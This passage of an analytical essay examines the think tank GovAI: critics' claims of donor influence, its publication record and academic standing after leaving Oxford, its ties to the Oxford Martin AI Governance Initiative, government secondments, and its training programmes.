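Later attacks targeted a wider group. In July 2026 six Republican congressmen asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy, including influence from China through "foreign-linked nonprofits". *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*, from the office of Rep. Lance Gooden, does not mention GovAI or its donors.

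In September 2026, Crozier argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were supporting organisations that warned about AI. GovAI's published defence against this kind of charge is that it refuses donations from companies, but this policy does not cover donors who own shares in AI companies.

Those shares could soon matter more. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next large increase in funding for AI safety depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of such shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. If strict new rules reduced the share price by a fifth, the annual donations would fall from $50 million to $40 million. A research group funded by this donor that recommended the rules would be supporting a policy that could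 slightly reduce its own budget.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many of the critics' attacks because they wanted AI to remain unregulated. He conceded that many groups warning about AI were well funded and deserved scepticism too. The critics' motives are a reason to check their claims carefully, but the donors' shareholdings are documented.

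### Papers against the donors' presumed interests

GovAI has published several proposals that AI companies could find inconvenient. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, set out how developers could jointly pause work if a model showed dangerous capabilities in tests. A donor who held shares in those companies, or wanted to stay on good terms with them, might have preferred that GovAI research something else.

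In 2025 GovAI's researchers criticised company policies that allow a developer to weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a risky model. They also proposed that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety policies, and helped write a paper arguing that companies' internal tests were not enough. These papers are good evidence that donors' investments did not make criticism of AI companies impossible.

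They are weaker evidence that GovAI criticises companies as freely as it would without any ties to them. GovAI also gives companies feedback on their safety policies, which requires their cooperation. A researcher might soften a criticism to keep that access, even if every donor sold their shares in those companies.

Papers that challenge Open Philanthropy's assumptions are harder to find. Such a paper might argue that transformative AI is a long way off, or that attention to extreme risks has done more harm than good. No title in GovAI's publication lists for 2023 and 2025 indicates a conclusion like these, although a paper's title may not show where it disagrees.

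GovAI and Open Philanthropy both expected AI to transform the world when that was still a speculative view, and by 2026 it was much easier to defend. Researchers who doubted it would have had little reason to apply to GovAI. The agreement between GovAI and Open Philanthropy therefore need not be a sign of pressure.

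## Academic standing after Oxford

When GovAI left Oxford, it gave up some advantages that grants to a nonprofit cannot buy, and others that it could replace with money and effort.

| What a university provides | What GovAI can do without one |
|---|---|
| Doctoral degrees | Host students enrolled elsewhere, but not award degrees |
| Academic titles | Create its own, such as research fellow |
| Ethics review of research on people | Pay an independent board, or work with university co-authors |
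| A library with journal subscriptions | Buy access, or rely on free copies |
| Visa sponsorship | Arrange and pay for visas itself |
| A name that officials and journals recognise | Build a reputation of its own |

GovAI could replace Oxford's visa support, and it now counts visa costs as part of its staff spending. Ethics review matters because GovAI surveys people. A university committee checks, for example, whether participants have agreed to take part and whether the researchers will protect their answers. A co-author's university can sometimes provide this review. Uppsala University may have done so for a study of local American officials that GovAI listed in 2025, whose first author was Uppsala's Sophia Hatz.

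### Doctoral places

In February 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $939,263 to FHI for new positions on the DPhil, Oxford's doctorate. If each student's fees and living costs came to $50,000 a year, the grant would pay for about six three-year doctorates.

FHI already had a scholarship scheme for students starting in 2019. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* described an offer of full funding, a desk at FHI and a chance to join the Research Scholars Programme. Applicants had to apply for an Oxford doctorate first, according to FHI's *Open Positions at FHI*. The donor could pay for a student and FHI could choose one, but only the university could admit the student and award the degree. A nonprofit with the same money could employ a researcher for three years, who would finish without a doctorate.

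GovAI researchers held doctoral places at Oxford, but probably not the ones Open Philanthropy's grant paid for. Jade Leung finished her thesis in 2019, before the grant, and Ben Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot became doctoral scholars that year. Open Philanthropy did not name the students it funded, and GovAI's annual reports don't link anyone to the grant.

GovAI can still work with doctoral students. In May 2024 its team included Jonas Schuett, who was finishing a law doctorate in Frankfurt; Alan Chan, a machine learning student at the Quebec institute Mila; and Peter Wills, a law student at Oxford.

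### Where GovAI's researchers published

The table uses the lists of papers in GovAI's annual reports to compare where they appeared before and after the move. It counts every entry in the main lists of publications, reports and working papers, but leaves out opinion articles, blog posts, policy submissions and separate lists of affiliates' work. Conference papers in published proceedings count alongside journal articles, because computer scientists treat them as a standard form of publication. Forthcoming articles count too, but book chapters and theses do not.

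| Period | Entries | Journals | Conference proceedings | Share in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 62% |
| 2020 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 65% |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | 7 | 1 | 22% |
| 2024 | 29 | At least 2 | At least 2 | At least 14% |

The share fell by more than half after GovAI left Oxford, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Up to 2021, GovAI named the journal or conference beside each paper. Later lists often gave only a link, usually to GovAI's own website, so they can miss later journal versions. GovAI also reported work in *Science* and at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 without marking it in the list. If that work was one paper in *Science* and two at ICML, the share for 2024 rises to 24%. The 2025 list names no venues, so a count for that year would be meaningless.

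Some of the fall also came earlier than the table suggests. Besides the five conference papers that GovAI reported for both 2019 and 2020, three journal articles appear in the lists for both 2020 and 2021. Counting each paper only once lowers the shares to 50% for 2020 and 43% for 2021. (Not every journal piece went through full peer review either. The 2021 count, for instance, includes a comment in *Nature*.)

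Much of the change seems to come from losing Allan Dafoe, who was an author of ten of the eleven journal and conference papers for 2020, including all six journal articles. Several were political science papers with little or no connection to AI, such as one in *International Organization* on how women's suffrage contributes to peace between democracies. GovAI still mentions that journal on its website as evidence of its researchers' standing.

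The later journal articles also depended on a few people. Schuett or the economist Anton Korinek wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight journal and conference papers from 2023 and early 2024. Both had ties to universities, where journal articles count towards a degree or a career. A researcher who plans to join a think tank or a government has less reason to spend a year revising an article for a journal.

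### University posts and the board

In May 2024, two of GovAI's eight core researchers, Korinek at the University of Virginia and Robert Trager at Oxford, held senior university posts. GovAI counted academics in its core team even if it did not officially employ them. The biographies of the five senior managers in the report for 2025 list no university posts.

The board has become more academic. In 2021 only one of GovAI's five advisers, Toby Ord, worked directly for a university research institute. Three of the five current directors have university posts: Ord, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. If Helen Toner is also counted, because her think tank, CSET, is part of Georgetown University, the totals are two in 2021 and four now.

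These directors can judge whether GovAI's research is good, but a board normally oversees money and management. It does not replace a journal's reviewers, who read each paper and can recommend against publishing it.

### Oxford's new centre for AI governance

AI governance research continued at Oxford after GovAI left. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across disciplines. Trager leads the initiative with Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist. Neither is a philosopher, so FHI would have struggled to appoint them.

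The initiative was running by February 2024, when the American deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, gave a talk on AI in criminal justice. It probably existed by October 2023. OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events calendar, lists a talk by Trager on 17 October that year, and the politics department introduced him as the initiative's co-director, though it could have updated his biography afterwards.

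The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 ($5,423,018) over four years for a programme there in technical AI governance, to support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. The grant is larger than any single award that Open Philanthropy has listed for GovAI. Its four-year term suits doctoral study, and the initiative now offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance. The grant does not show who pays for the initiative's other work.

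GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative share people and papers. Robert Trager, the initiative's co-director, also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the initiative's page *Robert Trager*. Ord is a senior researcher at the initiative and a director of GovAI. Leonie Koessler was a research scholar at GovAI and an affiliate of the initiative. The initiative announced her secondment to the European AI Office in *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter*.

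In April 2024 the initiative hosted a seminar on *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation. Trager and Osborne had written it with GovAI's Lennart Heim and others. GovAI includes it among its own publications, so adding up the two organisations' achievements would count some of them twice.

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, thanked Trager in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), giving his title at the Oxford initiative first and his GovAI title second. This shows that GovAI can still benefit from an Oxford connection through its members, though it doesn't prove that Oxford's name carries more weight.

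### Peer scrutiny and independence from donors

People who value GovAI's academic roots could argue that leaving Oxford weakened outside checks on its research and made it more dependent on donors. Others could reply that GovAI became faster, more useful to governments and freer to train people who do not want a degree. There is evidence for both views, although leaving Oxford contributed less to each change than it first appears.

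The publication counts support the concern about scrutiny, though GovAI has arranged some review of its own. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Luca Righetti's 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism. Their typical estimates were similar to Righetti's, though all the forecasts were very uncertain. Such a review can catch mistakes, but GovAI can publish a report even if the reviewers dislike it, whereas a journal editor can reject a paper.

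In November 2024 GovAI and Britain's AI Security Institute held a conference on companies' safety commitments, with 51 accepted papers and about 100 participants.

However, GovAI's first home, the Future of Humanity Institute, was never a typical academic department. The institute wrote that it had tried to shield its researchers "from ordinary academic pressures". GovAI was already publishing working papers and preprints at Oxford, including two of its main works of 2020, one on cooperative AI and one on trustworthy AI development.

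The argument about donors is weaker. Researchers whose university pays them from its own funds can keep their jobs even when a donor dislikes their conclusions. GovAI already depended heavily on grants at Oxford, so university employment gave it little of this protection. The new Oxford initiative has taken millions from the same donor. Korinek's professorship in Virginia probably makes him more independent than either organisation could.

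### Speed and access to governments

*Frontier AI Regulation* shows the value of publishing quickly. GovAI released it as a report in July 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited it in written testimony to the US Senate dated 26 July. Schuett's paper on internal audits at AI companies was a preprint in 2023 but appears as a journal article only in GovAI's list for 2024. A similar delay would have kept *Frontier AI Regulation* out of Bengio's testimony and probably out of the preparations for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Oxford did not prevent its researchers from publishing preprints, but an organisation that doesn't need journal articles can publish preprints routinely.

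The paper was also cited in testimony to the US House of Representatives and in an interim international scientific report on AI safety. GovAI's report on open-sourcing had at least some influence on the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, where it was cited.

Official citations are good evidence that policymakers and their advisers know GovAI's work, but they are not fully independent judgments of its quality. Ben Clifford, a research scholar at GovAI, was project manager of the international report that cited *Frontier AI Regulation*. GovAI (2026) lists Garfinkel and Sam Manning among the writers of the full report that followed in 2025. The people who write such reports know their colleagues' papers. *Frontier AI Regulation* also had 24 authors, several from universities and companies, so GovAI's name was only one reason to take it seriously.

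Secondments show a different kind of trust, because a government brings the researcher in to work for it. Markus Anderljung joined the British Cabinet Office in 2022 as a senior policy specialist. Other staff later went to the technology department and the AI Security Institute, and two worked in the OECD's strategic foresight unit. GovAI's reports for 2019 and 2020 mention no secondments.

Governments became much more interested in AI over the same period, so GovAI might have received many of these requests even if it had stayed at Oxford. Ding and Toner testified to the US Congress about China's AI development in 2019, while GovAI was still part of the university. The new Oxford initiative also has good access. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* says the initiative's affiliates hold senior roles at the European AI Office and Britain's AI Safety Institute.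 The school was promoting its own work, but Koessler's secondment supports part of the claim.

### Training without degrees

The freedom to design its own courses is a clearer gain for GovAI. In 2025 it ran a part-time, twelve-week policy course that people could take alongside a job, and 16 people completed it. For 2026 it planned a fellowship track for people who work in communications, fundraising or operations. A university could offer such training, but would find it hard to award a research degree for a three-month fundraising project.

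The available results are favourable but rest on participants' own judgment, and people who enjoyed a programme may overestimate its effects. In a 2024 survey, former fellows estimated on average that the three-month fellowship had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%.

GovAI had started its fellowship at Oxford, so independence mainly helped the fellowship expand. The money for the 19 student-years in the earlier example would pay for about 75 three-month fellowships if the annual cost per person were the same. A fellowship can help someone change careers, but it can't replace several years of research training. GovAI still relies on universities for that training. John Halstead, who leads its work on threat modelling, and Noemi Dreksler, who leads its surveys, both have Oxford doctorates.
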